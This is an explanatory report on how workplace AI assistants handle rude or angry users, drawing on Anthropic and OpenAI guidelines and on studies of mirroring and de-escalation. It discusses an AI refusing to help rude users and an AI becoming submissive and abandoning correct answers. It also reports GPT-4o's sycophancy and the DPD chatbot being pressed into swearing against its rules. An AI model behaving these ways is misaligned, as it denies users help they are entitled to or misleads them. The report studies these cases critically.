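| Late 2024 to October 2025 | Several, up to Haiku 4.5 | Respond normally and mention the feedback button |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | No need to apologise; may insist on kindness and dignity |
| January 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Own mistakes without grovelling; don't become submissive under abuse; stay focused on the problem |
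| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Own mistakes without grovelling; may insist on kindness and dignity; stay polite; give one warning before ending the conversation |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | As in January, in fewer words |
| November 2026 | Opus 5 | Same as Fable 5.1 |

In the first of these prompts, Anthropic covered unhappy users and rude users in a single sentence. The assistant was to answer both normally and point them to the "thumbs down" button, which sends feedback to the company. For message B, it would correct the formula and then mention the button. Mentioning the button makes sense in Anthropic's own app but much less in an employer's tool, which may not have one.

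In November 2025 Anthropic gave Claude separate instructions for unhappy users and rude ones. Claude was still to tell unhappy users about the feedback button, but it no longer needed to apologise to someone who was "unnecessarily rude, mean, or insulting" and could insist on better treatment. Anthropic added the same wording to the prompts for two smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on 19 November (Willison, 2025).

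Under that version, Claude could have answered B by asking the user to drop the insults. Anthropic allowed this but did not require it, and did not tell Claude to withhold the formula until the user complied. But the instruction used the word "insist", which usually implies a consequence if the other person refuses. It didn't specify one, so a model could have taken it as grounds for refusing to help.

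Eight weeks later, Anthropic replaced the passage with a new section on mistakes and criticism. It kept the points that Claude deserves respectful engagement and doesn't have to apologise to rude people, but removed the sentence about insisting on kindness. Most of the new text addressed the opposite danger, that a model under attack apologises too much, criticises itself and gives in. A model that grows more submissive with each insult may drop a correct answer or accept a false accusation because the user is angry or insistent, which damages the work.

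The January text fits message B well. The assistant got three formulas wrong, so it should admit that and then fix the problem. "I got that wrong three times. The formulas stopped at row 200, and =SUM(D:D) covers the whole column" does both. This reply doesn't apologise, and under Anthropic's wording it doesn't need to, because the user was rude. One brief apology would not break the rule either. Anthropic wants to avoid a paragraph of self-reproach before the formula.

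The June prompt for Fable 5 looks like an exception. Anthropic restored the right to insist on kindness and dignity, and told Claude to stay polite and give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. Anthropic had used the shortened form of the January text in a prompt dated 28 May, and returned to exactly that wording for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic gave no reason in the prompts for either change.

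Anthropic may have moved the warning to other instructions instead of dropping it. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, its answer described separate instructions, outside the published prompt, to try several times to redirect an abusive user and then give a clear warning. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the model's account of those instructions. Still, the published prompts may make Anthropic's policy look more changeable than it is.

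The latest wording in the table dates from 9 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* has the same text for an older model on that date. Fable 5.2 was already available by then, and its instructions could differ, just as Fable 5's differed from a prompt Anthropic had issued less than two weeks before.

The constitution gives Claude more freedom than the recent prompts suggest. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be helpful out of self-assured generosity rather than servility, and to feel free to set boundaries when it meets insults, malice or sustained abuse. Message B is an insult, so a short objection to "useless idiot" seems permissible. But they also observe that the bar for expressing feelings is high in professional settings, and they expect Claude to respect similar norms. A human accountant who had just got three formulas wrong would probably let the remark go,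 and a reply about how the insult made Claude feel would be out of place.

Refusing to fix the formula would be much harder to defend. In its prompts for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude to decline a request only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and says that merely uncomfortable requests don't meet that bar. Fixing a formula that adds up a column carries no such risk, however rudely the user asks.

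OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec says the assistant should be professional by default without sounding stiff, and should not insult anyone unprompted, even as a joke. An assistant following these rules would not call a rude user an idiot back or give them a patronising lecture on manners. Anthropic's instruction to treat people with warmth and kindness rules out the same replies.

The companies differ more in what they say about how the assistant itself should be treated. OpenAI's style rules cover how the assistant should treat people, whereas Anthropic also writes that Claude deserves respect. Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status, and that it cares about Claude's wellbeing partly for Claude's own sake. They also give a practical reason, that a model's psychological security may affect its judgement and safety.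 Someone unconvinced by the first reason could still accept the second, since an assistant that panics under criticism is likely to do worse work.

### What may the operator change?

Both companies let the business that deploys the model change how it talks to users. Under the constitution, operators can adjust Claude's default behaviour and restrict what users may change, and Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. An employer can therefore ban swearing, require a formal register or tell the assistant to leave out expressions of sympathy, without explaining why.

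However, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to preserve users' basic dignity whatever the operator says, which includes refusing to demean them in ways they would not want. When an employee sends message A, an employer could have the assistant keep its own language clean, but could not have it call the employee unprofessional and mock them for losing the file.

The style rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that developers (its word for operators) and users can change, but a developer's instruction outranks a user's. If an employer bans profanity and an employee asks the assistant to swear along, the ban takes priority under both companies' rules. Without a ban, the assistant could normally swear at the employee's request.

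### Dialect is the main omission

Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 never mentions dialect, but a few of its general instructions are related. Anthropic tells Claude not to make negative assumptions about a person's judgement or abilities, and to be wary of humour built on stereotypes. An older prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the archive that ends in October 2025, has a more closely related instruction not to correct a person's terminology, even where the model would have chosen other words.

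For message D, these instructions would discourage Claude from correcting "don't be loading" or simplifying its answer because of the user's grammar. They would not help it recognise that the phrase describes a repeated failure. OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule on using accents respectfully, but it concerns how the assistant itself speaks aloud.

The omission matters because the rules on rude users only work if the assistant can tell who is being rude. Wu and colleagues found that models often changed their judgement of a tweet's mood when its dialect changed. If Claude mistook dialect for hostility, it could follow Anthropic's instructions and still treat a polite person as a rude one, for example by not apologising for its own mistake. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that dialect and casual profanity are not signs of hostility might help a little.

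### Why a written rule is weak evidence of behaviour

Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. They promise that Anthropic will report such gaps, for instance in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each model. A grovelling reply to message B departs from the rules, but readers can't tell from the rules how common such replies are.

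System prompts affect behaviour. In testing Mythos 5.1, the model that underlies Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat website's prompt improved the model's results. The tests concerned safety and did not measure how the model responds to insults. Still, they give employers a reason for caution, because a model that is polite on Anthropic's website may be less polite in a product with a different prompt.

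A rule can also indicate a problem with the model. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed that Anthropic had dropped its instructions against writing actions between asterisks and using the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumed that the new model no longer needed them. By the same reasoning, Anthropic may have added the instruction against self-abasement because earlier models behaved that way when users became hostile.

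Such guesses are risky. Within six weeks, Anthropic was again telling Claude in a prompt to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly". Perhaps the habit had come back or never gone away. Outsiders can see when Anthropic changes an instruction, but they rarely learn how the model behaved before or whether the new wording worked.

Employers can test this by sending message B to their own assistant fifty times, with its real system prompt and three failed formulas earlier in the conversation. They can then count how many replies contain a correct formula, a demand for politeness or more than one apology. Repeating the test without the insult would show how much of the result is due to the rudeness.

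## Mirroring the user's language

An assistant can copy a user's brevity and formality, their swearing, their dialect or their hostility, and each of these needs to be judged separately. A reply to message A, about the macro that wiped a sheet, can be as blunt as the message without a swear word. Evidence that people like blunt replies doesn't show whether they want a machine to use their dialect.

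### The general argument

Someone who favours mirroring of any kind could argue as follows:

1. People adapt their speech to the people they talk to.
2. Adapting builds rapport.
3. Rapport helps people get work done.
4. People respond to a machine's adaptation as they would to a person's.

If all four are true, an assistant that adapts to its user should be more useful than one that doesn't.

The social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues developed communication accommodation theory to explain why people change how they talk depending on who is listening. Speakers converge, or move towards the other person's style, to reduce social distance. They diverge to mark a difference, as when someone's accent gets stronger in front of an outsider. They can also over-accommodate, which means converging further than the listener wants, so the theory predicts that some mirroring will backfire. An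 example is an English person putting on a Scottish accent to talk to a Scot.

Much convergence is unconscious and involves small words such as "the", "but" and "not". Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. For any feature, such as a negating word, the score is

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the message had it) − P(reply has the feature).

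Suppose 30% of all replies contain a negation, but 51% of replies to messages with a negation do. The score is then 0.21. A score of 0 would mean that the wording of the message made no difference. These are the average scores for English:

| Who is replying | Small function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
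| People in technical support chats | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

People adapted their language to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other, while ChatGPT adapted considerably more. Some of the noun score probably comes from staying on topic, since an assistant can hardly explain a macro without writing "macro". But the same gap appears in small words and in the other seven languages.

The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and newer models may copy less. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen open models continue existing dialogues. They found that models with extra training in following instructions generally converged less than those without it, and that larger models converged slightly less than smaller ones. Still, an employer who tells an assistant to mirror its users may strengthen a tendency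 the model already has.

The evidence that adaptation builds rapport is weaker than it looks. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, review research in which pairs of people who matched each other's function words also had more rapport and more stable relationships. This is a correlation, and people who already get on may come to talk alike.

### Do people respond to a machine in the same way?

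Brandt and Wang also ran an experiment in which 162 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. In one version, software analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and gave the model instructions for adjusting its style, for example by being more casual. The other version always used a "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal" style.

People were more satisfied with the fixed style, by 0.35 standard deviations, and found it more personal. They also thought it adapted to them more, rating it 4.14 out of 5 for adaptation, compared with 3.74 for the version that actually adapted. Ratings of trust and rapport did not differ significantly.

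Brandt and Wang suspect that the constant adjustments made the chatbot seem incoherent. This fits their finding that the two versions matched users' function words about equally well on average, though the fixed style drifted away from the user's as the chat went on. So the experiment is better evidence against changing style at every turn than against resembling the user. It also involved small talk with a companion, and someone who needs help with a broken spreadsheet may want something else.

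Other results are mixed. Brandt and Wang cite work by Spillner and Wenig (2021) in which a task felt less demanding when the chatbot aligned its language with the user's. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) tested a voice agent on 30 people and found no significant effect of style matching on trust. Users with a considerate conversational style seemed to trust the matching version more (4.56 against 3.6), but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

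In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested the link between rapport and work in a more practical way. They asked 470 Americans to find an embassy on a map within eight minutes. Some got help from a friendly chatbot, some from a direct one, and the rest had only written instructions. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave the same route.

About 76% of people using the friendly chatbot found the embassy, compared with 62% of those using the direct one. The friendly chatbot also scored about 6 points higher for satisfaction, on a scale from 19 to 133. People with written instructions and no chatbot did best. Neither chatbot mirrored its users, so the study tests only whether a pleasant manner helps. Even that result is ambiguous, because the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when people seemed confused, which may have helped more than its warmth.

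Satisfaction was also a poor guide to success. People who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who didn't, but nobody had told participants whether they were right. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to succeed. At work, people usually learn soon whether a formula works, so their satisfaction should reflect success better than it did here.

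The general argument for mirroring is weakest at its last step, which assumes that people welcome a machine's adaptation as they would a colleague's. Nobody has shown that they reliably do, and the best direct test suggests the opposite. Any good case for mirroring therefore has to depend on what the assistant is copying.

### Matching length and formality

The case for answering a short message briefly doesn't need rapport at all. Message A is thirteen words long and gives a deadline, so its writer probably doesn't want to read three paragraphs. A reply could be:

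"Don't save the file. Open File > Info > Version History and restore the copy from before the macro ran. Then paste the macro here and I'll find the line that clears the sheet."

This matches A's directness by leaving out greetings and sympathy and beginning with what could make matters worse. It is longer than A because the user needs the steps. Matching length exactly would be a mistake, and people don't consistently do it with each other. Blevins and colleagues found that people's replies matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than random replies did in only one of three sets of dialogues. The models matched length more closely than people did in 62.5% of the comparisons.

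The direct chatbot in the embassy experiment shows that an assistant can cut too much. If the user in A replies "what? where", the assistant should explain the step again in more detail, even though the question is only two words.

Formality is similar. Contractions and plain verbs suit A, and a user who writes in full, courteous paragraphs may prefer a more formal reply. But Brandt and Wang's result suggests choosing a register and mostly keeping to it. A user who is polite in the morning and curt in the afternoon shouldn't feel that they are dealing with two assistants.

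### Swearing back

A mirrored reply to A might begin, "Shit, that's terrible timing. Don't save the file." There is a decent argument for this. The user swore first, so the word is unlikely to offend them. Swearing together is a sign of solidarity in some teams, as it was in the New Zealand soap factory, and a clean reply to a colleague who swears can come across as disapproval. The expletive also shows, faster than a sentence of formal sympathy would, that the assistant has registered how bad the problem is.

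The closest experimental evidence comes from research on robots. For *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) made videos of a robot bumping into a table, knocking over a cup and dropping a pen. After each mistake, the robot either stayed silent, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore. Every participant watched all the versions.

The 76 students found the swearing robot the funniest and felt closest to it. It also made them the most uncomfortable, and they liked it less than the mild one. Much of the dislike came from one word, "Goddammit". Without the video containing that word, the swearing and mild robots no longer differed significantly in discomfort or likeability.

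In a second study, of 98 adults from the wider US population, swearing again caused more discomfort and made the robot less likeable, and this time dropping "Goddammit" didn't change the result. The advantages in humour and closeness were no longer significant.

The researchers then had a real robot hand out gift bags on a campus, where it bumped into the table in front of 52 people. Of those who heard it say "dammit", 88% called it relatable, compared with 65% of those who heard "oops" and 17% of those who heard nothing. The difference between "dammit" and "oops" was not significant, but with only 17 people in each of those groups, a difference would have had to be very large to reach significance.

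In all three studies, most of the benefit came from the robot acknowledging its mistake, and swearing added little reliable benefit. This finding applies most directly to message B, where the assistant has produced three wrong formulas. "I got that wrong" acknowledges the mistake as well as "Shit, I got that wrong" does. The finding applies less well to message A, because nobody in the studies had sworn at the robot first, and a user who swears might take an expletive better than a bystander would. Even that is uncertain, since one person who met the campus robot told the researchers, "I actually didn't like it and I am a swearer."

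A request to swear is a different matter. In the best-known case, from January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a missing parcel through the chatbot of the delivery firm DPD. According to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), the chatbot couldn't put him through to a person, so he asked it for a joke, then for a poem about how bad it was, and then to swear. It replied that it wasn't allowed to curse, but when he pressed, it wrote "Fuck yeah!" and promised to be as helpful as possible.

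One post about the exchange got 800,000 views in a day, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. The University of Sydney (2026) blames companies for launching such tools without adequate oversight. Both explanations could be true, since better testing might have caught a faulty update.

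The DPD chatbot swore because a customer asked it to, so the incident is poor evidence about mirroring. It does show that rapport is worth little without a solution. The customer, Beauchamp, wrote that he was "No closer to finding my parcel, but had an entertaining 10 minutes". The incident also shows a risk to companies, since people can share a screenshot of an assistant swearing without the request that prompted it. In a workplace, a manager or colleague looking at the same screen is more likely to see it.

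On balance, the assistant should leave the expletive out of its reply to A. Including it might earn a little warmth from some users, but the clean version is just as helpful. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules also support leaving it out when a user has sworn once. If the user then writes "you can swear, you know" and the employer hasn't banned it, the assistant has no good reason to be prim about it.

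### Copying dialect

ChatGPT tended to copy its users, but it answered nearly all of them in standard English, whatever variety they wrote in. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 informal texts by native writers of ten varieties of English and counted the distinctive features of each variety in its replies. The replies to Standard American English contained 78% as many of these features as the texts themselves, compared with 3% for African American English.

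To test whether correcting this would help, the researchers told the models to match the style and tone of each text and had native speakers rate the results. When GPT-3.5 imitated the texts, its ratings for understanding them fell by 6% on average, and its ratings for stereotyping rose by 9%. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for understanding and also seemed warmer, but they scored 18% higher for stereotyping.

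The researchers didn't collect GPT-4 replies without imitation, so its extra stereotyping could come from the imitation, the model, or both. The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was larger for standard American and British English (39%) than for the other varieties (14%). This suggests that the imitation was at least partly responsible, since a more capable model may exaggerate every variety it imitates. Both models are now old, and current ones can surely write more convincing AAE, but that doesn't mean people want them to.

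In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) tested how 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 users of queer slang responded to an assistant that used their own variety. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of someone's watch. The assistant suggested answers in standard English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

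The AAE speakers accepted slightly more suggestions from the standard English assistant (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations). They also trusted it more (0.19), were more satisfied with it (0.20) and found it less frustrating (0.21). Their preference for standard English was clearer when they had to choose between the two assistants (0.44). The users of queer slang had no overall preference. The assistant that used slang gave them a stronger sense that someone was there, but they also found it more frustrating.

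Their comments help explain the numbers. One AAE speaker liked the dialect version because "Her answers felt more like me talking." Another thought it sounded "like a joke and not natural", and some objected to a machine using AAE at all, particularly if its programmers weren't Black. A queer participant pointed out that even people who use the slang don't use it constantly.

This is good evidence against having an assistant use AAE because its user is Black. It is weaker evidence about mirroring, because the participants clicked buttons rather than writing to the assistant in their own words. Someone who sends message D has chosen to write "don't be loading" and might welcome a reply in the same style. The AAE suggestions also came from a small set of stock phrases that GPT-4 had translated, and a more natural version might have done better.

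The best argument for copying D's grammar is fairness. Many AAE speakers switch to standard English at work because colleagues judge them for speaking AAE, and an assistant that answers every message in standard English may seem to confirm that only standard English is fit for work. Some of the preference for standard English in the experiment may come from the same prejudice. One participant said that the AAE assistant sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English", which is a judgement of the dialect, not of the quality of the help. If prejudice does shape the average preference, designing assistants around that preference could help sustain it.

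The argument is serious, but it supports letting users choose a dialect more than having the assistant pick one. From a single line like D, the assistant would be guessing at the user's background, and a wrong guess or a clumsy imitation could feel like mockery. The assistant could also get the facts wrong. A model that wrote "the file don't be loading right now" about a single failure would copy the sound of D's grammar but miss that it indicates repetition.

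What the assistant can do is understand the dialect and answer just as directly:

"If it fails every time, the link to the source is probably broken. You can check where the Q3 query points under Data > Queries & Connections. What error do you get?"

The first clause of the reply uses the information in "be" without repeating the word. The reply doesn't correct the user, and it is no more formal than the question. An assistant that reliably responded this way would also address part of the fairness argument, because people could write as they normally do and still get a good answer. If the user asks for replies in AAE, the assistant can try, and the user can judge how good the result is.

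### Matching hostility and mood

The assistant has very little reason to call the user an idiot in reply to B. Friendly insults depend on a shared history, and an employee whose formula has just failed for the third time has none with a spreadsheet assistant. Shippy and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which robots broke social norms during a card game by insulting people, cheating or cursing. The insults and cheating left lasting bad feelings, but people found the cursing funny. Researchers have also tested agents that retaliate against abusive users, though mainly as an alternative to calming them down.

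An assistant can match a user's anger more subtly by joining in against someone else. In message C, the user jokes about killing Dave over an early meeting. "Dave has it coming" would match the user's mood, but it would insult an absent colleague and do nothing about the 8 a.m. meeting. "Want me to suggest 10 a.m. instead?" keeps the informal tone and offers a way to fix the problem.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version showed this kind of agreement. It flattered people excessively and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

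Many people blamed an instruction to mirror the user. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of ChatGPT's system prompt from before and after OpenAI's first attempt at a fix. The earlier prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The later one included instructions to be warm but honest and to avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee had also said publicly that a system message had caused unintended behaviour, which seemed to confirm the explanation.

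Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI says several changes to training, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the model's flattery. One change rewarded the model for replies that got a thumbs-up from users, whose feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting flattery.

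That was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed. It is also unclear whether the "vibe" instruction, even if harmless before, made the updated model's behaviour worse. OpenAI used the new prompt to reduce the damage while it restored the old model, but that prompt also explicitly told the model not to flatter, so any improvement might have come from that instruction. The episode therefore can't show that telling a model to match people's tone makes it flatter them.

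OpenAI's GPT‑4o update is better evidence about how companies should test mirroring. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead although some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An employer who compares a mirroring assistant with a plain one could make the same mistake by counting only thumbs-up ratings. The employer should also check how often each version fixes the user's spreadsheet, and whether the mirroring one still tells angry users when they are wrong.

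## De-escalating: acknowledging anger and solving the problem

De-escalation tries to lower the user's anger, whereas mirroring copies their style. Few people would object to a reply that acknowledges the anger and offers a solution, but it is harder to decide how much of each to include. Studies of airline passengers, furious customers on social media and people who abuse voice assistants suggest different balances.

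### Five steps

A complete de-escalating reply has five steps. In message B, the user calls the assistant a useless idiot after three formulas that stopped at row 200, and the steps could look like this:

1. Name the problem: "All three formulas stopped at row 200."
2. Acknowledge the effect: "You've had to redo this three times."
3. Own the fault, if there is one: "I set the range wrong."
4. Act: "=SUM(D:D) adds up the whole column."
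5. Confirm: "To check it, change a number below row 200 and see whether the total changes."

One sentence can cover several steps. "My formulas stopped at row 200" both names the problem and owns it.

The assistant should accept blame when it is at fault, but accepting blame just to please an angry person is capitulation, even if it sounds polite. In message A, a macro has wiped the user's sheet. If the assistant wrote the macro, it should say so. If a colleague wrote it, "I'm sorry, my macro did that" would be false and could send the user looking for the fault in the wrong place.

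Confirming that the formula works is easy to leave out, but the user in B has already seen three formulas that looked right. A quick test lets them rely on the fourth without taking the assistant's word for it.

Of the five steps, only acknowledging the effect is disputed. The other four belong in any competent correction, whether or not the user is angry. Acknowledgement makes the reply longer without fixing the problem, so we need some evidence that it helps.

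### The case for calming people first

Crisis negotiators, who talk to people in situations such as sieges, used to concentrate on solving the problem. The FBI's negotiation unit did not recognise until 1997 that negotiators first had to lower the person's anger or distress, because people in that state tend to reject solutions. *Complaint De-Escalation Strategies on Social Media* (Herhausen, Grewal and colleagues, 2022) recounts this history and argues that a furious customer is in a milder version of the same state.

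They tested two ways of calming customers who complain in writing. One was active listening, which they measured by how closely a company's reply matched the customer's use of small grammatical words such as "the", "not" and "you". This is much like the matching that Blevins found in ChatGPT's replies. For each of nine types of word, the score is

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001),

where a is the percentage of words in the complaint that belong to the type, and b is the percentage in the reply. (The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero.) If personal pronouns make up 20% of the complaint and 10% of the reply, the match is about 1 − 10/30, or 0.67. A reply's overall score is the average for the nine types.

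The other was empathy, measured as the percentage of words in the reply that came from a list of 112 words, word stems and phrases, such as "understand", "upset" and "caring".

The researchers applied these measures to 682 complaints to German service companies on Facebook, 5,068 to a large American airline on Facebook and 564 to a British retailer on Twitter. In every case the company had replied in public and the customer had answered, so they could check whether the customer's answer expressed gratitude.

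For very angry complaints, in which 5% of the words were ones like "furious", each extra percentage point of empathy words in the reply was associated with higher odds of gratitude, by an estimated 38% in the German data, 11% for the airline and 90% for the British retailer. Replies that more closely matched the customer's use of small words also received more gratitude, though the increases were smaller. With calmer customers, empathy words made a significant difference only at the retailer.

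The correlations are consistent in direction, but their sizes vary too much to plan around any one of them. They also don't establish cause, since staff may write more warmly to customers who already seem easier to please.

Experiments address that objection. In one, 315 Americans imagined a delayed flight and a missing suitcase, and read an angry complaint that they might have posted. They then saw a reply that asked for a private message but didn't solve the problem. They rated their feelings on a scale from 1 ("very mellow") to 7 ("very fired up"). Ratings fell by 1.27 points after an empathetic reply, 1.13 after one that matched the complaint's style and 0.73 after a neutral one. Empathy helped, but the drop after the neutral reply was more than half as large as the drop after the empathetic one.

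Another experiment, with 851 people, varied the amount of empathy in the reply. Among those with the angrier complaint, average gratitude rose from 2.76 out of 7 to 3.61 with moderate empathy and 4.04 with high empathy. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the most empathetic reply brought angry customers from ungrateful to roughly neutral, which seems a fair estimate of how much kind words can help while the suitcase is still missing.

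### When sympathy gets in the way

Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018), in *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, studied conversations in which someone was also trying to fix the problem. They took 102 disputes between passengers and airline staff from *Airline*, a television series filmed at British and American airports, and split each one into segments of 20 to 60 seconds.

They used the soundtrack to count two kinds of words that the staff spoke. Problem-solving words included "because", "investigate" and "transfer". Relational words, which express sympathy or courtesy, included "sorry", "appreciate" and "hello". Research assistants watched the video without sound and judged the passengers' satisfaction from their faces and gestures.

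The table shows how strongly problem-solving words raised satisfaction, depending on how many relational words came with them:

| Relational words | Start of dispute | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.28 | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Many | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.25 |

Neither the 0.10 nor the negative figures are statistically different from zero. So a lot of sympathy wiped out the benefit of good problem-solving but didn't make it harmful. The loss grew as the dispute went on. Smiling and other cheerful gestures had a similar effect.

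Television footage is imperfect data because the producers cut each dispute to ten minutes or less, and staff may apologise most when they have nothing better to offer. Marinova and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 568 people who had recently flown. Each listened to one recorded conversation about a lost bag or a missed flight, and the customer got the same outcome in every recording.

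With little sympathy, better problem-solving raised satisfaction by 0.78 for the lost bag and 0.94 for the missed flight. With a lot of sympathy, the gains shrank to 0.21 (not significant) and 0.44. Adding sympathy lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 when problem-solving was good and made no significant difference when it was poor.

This result is hard to interpret because the employee used the same number of words in every version, so extra sympathy replaced other content. Listeners may have minded the missing content more than the added sympathy. The distinction may not matter much for a chat assistant, since a user with a deadline will read only so many words before looking for the formula.

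### Why the two findings differ

In Herhausen and colleagues' experiments, the company hadn't fixed anything, so participants had only its words to judge. The passengers in Marinova and colleagues' study were watching someone work on their problem, and each further "sorry" may have looked like a pause in that work. Both results could easily be true, since sympathy may help while there is no solution and distract once there is one.

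The two teams also counted different things. Herhausen and colleagues' empathy list includes "fix", "resolve", "my mistake" and "you're right". By this measure, "My mistake, I'll fix it" is a very empathetic reply, although it mentions nobody's feelings. Part of what they call empathy is closer to what Marinova and colleagues call solving. "Sorry" isn't on the list because Herhausen and colleagues recorded apologies separately. An apology was associated with 22% higher odds of gratitude at the airline but made no clear difference in the other two sets of complaints. Marinova and colleagues counted "sorry" as relational, along with "help", which is on Herhausen and colleagues' empathy list.

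Neither situation quite matches that of an assistant at work. Herhausen and colleagues identify two gaps in the research, on combining calming with problem-solving and on private text chats between two parties, and message B involves both.

The amount of sympathy should probably depend on whether the assistant has a fix. If it can restore the sheet in message A, it should start with the steps. If no earlier version exists, it can offer little more than an acknowledgement, and "I can't get that version back, and I know you present at five" is better than "No earlier version exists."

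A study of a chatbot that had to deliver bad news offers some support for this. In *It seemed like an annoying woman* (Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues, 2021), 127 people played students with questions about exam registration. The chatbot gave everyone the same information in one of three styles. When a student had missed the deadline, the empathetic version began "I'm really sorry, but", while a blunt one began "You have to pay attention to registration deadlines!" The third used impersonal official language.

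Participants rated the empathetic version more likeable than the official one (by 0.74 points on a five-point scale) and the blunt one (by 0.66). Seven complained that the blunt one was rude or harsh. The participants weren't angry and had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show that the apology would have calmed anyone, but it is a decent argument against scolding. An assistant would make the same mistake as the blunt chatbot if, before helping the user in message A, it told them to keep backups in future.

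### Do angry people trust a sympathetic chatbot?

Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, tested anger and sympathy together. They asked 277 people in Chicago to imagine a dispute with a landlord over a deposit. Half read a version meant to make them angry, which used capital letters and exclamation marks and added that the heating had failed in a harsh winter. Participants then got legal information from a plain chatbot, an empathetic chatbot or a page of frequently asked questions.

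The two chatbots followed the same legal logic. The empathetic one said "you" where the plain one said "the tenant", used phrases like "Let us think this through" and sometimes added that it truly cared about the user's experiences. These were the average trust scores:

| Source of information | Calm readers | Angry readers |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic chatbot | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Plain chatbot | 15.6 | 15.7 |
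| Page of questions and answers | 16.3 | 16.8 |

Calm people trusted the empathetic chatbot two points more than the plain one, but angry people trusted it half a point less and trusted the static page most. The half-point drop could be chance, but the lack of a two-point gain among angry people probably isn't. Helpfulness ratings didn't show the same pattern.

This result warrants caution because the paper gives two inconsistent accounts of which groups received which treatment. The chatbot also followed fixed rules, whereas a modern model can fit its sympathy to what the user wrote.

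Still, the finding seems at odds with Herhausen and colleagues' experiments, in which angry customers did respond to empathy. One possible explanation is that the replies in those experiments came from an airline employee, who could plausibly care about a lost suitcase. "We truly care about you" is harder to believe from a program, and anger may make people less willing to overlook that. Nobody tested this explanation, but it suggests that an assistant should acknowledge facts ("that's three attempts") and leave out claims about its own feelings.

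### Does it help to let people vent?

The assistant could instead encourage the user to vent until the anger passes, for example by saying "Tell me everything that's gone wrong today." This approach is based on catharsis theory, the idea that expressing anger uses it up.

Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. *It might be time to rethink how we handle anger* reports that activities that stir the body up, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had little or no effect on anger, and that some made things worse. In that article, Bushman says there is "not a shred of scientific evidence" for catharsis theory.

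The review may not contradict the professionals who said in interviews that they swear for release. Its examples of activities that stir people up are physical exercise, whereas typing "this fucking macro" takes a second and hardly raises the pulse. Swearing could also feel like a release without reducing anger. The review gives an assistant good reason not to invite a rant, but it doesn't justify objecting to a swear word.

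That doesn't mean the assistant should recommend deep breathing, either. The calming activities worked for people who did them, often presumably because they wanted to be less angry. Someone who has just lost a sheet and has to present at five would probably take "Try a few deep breaths" as an insult. Deep breathing also doesn't remove the cause of the anger, which the assistant can often do.

### Experiments with abused machines

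Around 2020, researchers began to test how voice assistants should answer abuse. Those assistants relied heavily on fixed scripts and could do far less than today's language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still help show what "empathy" can and can't achieve when the target of the abuse is a machine.

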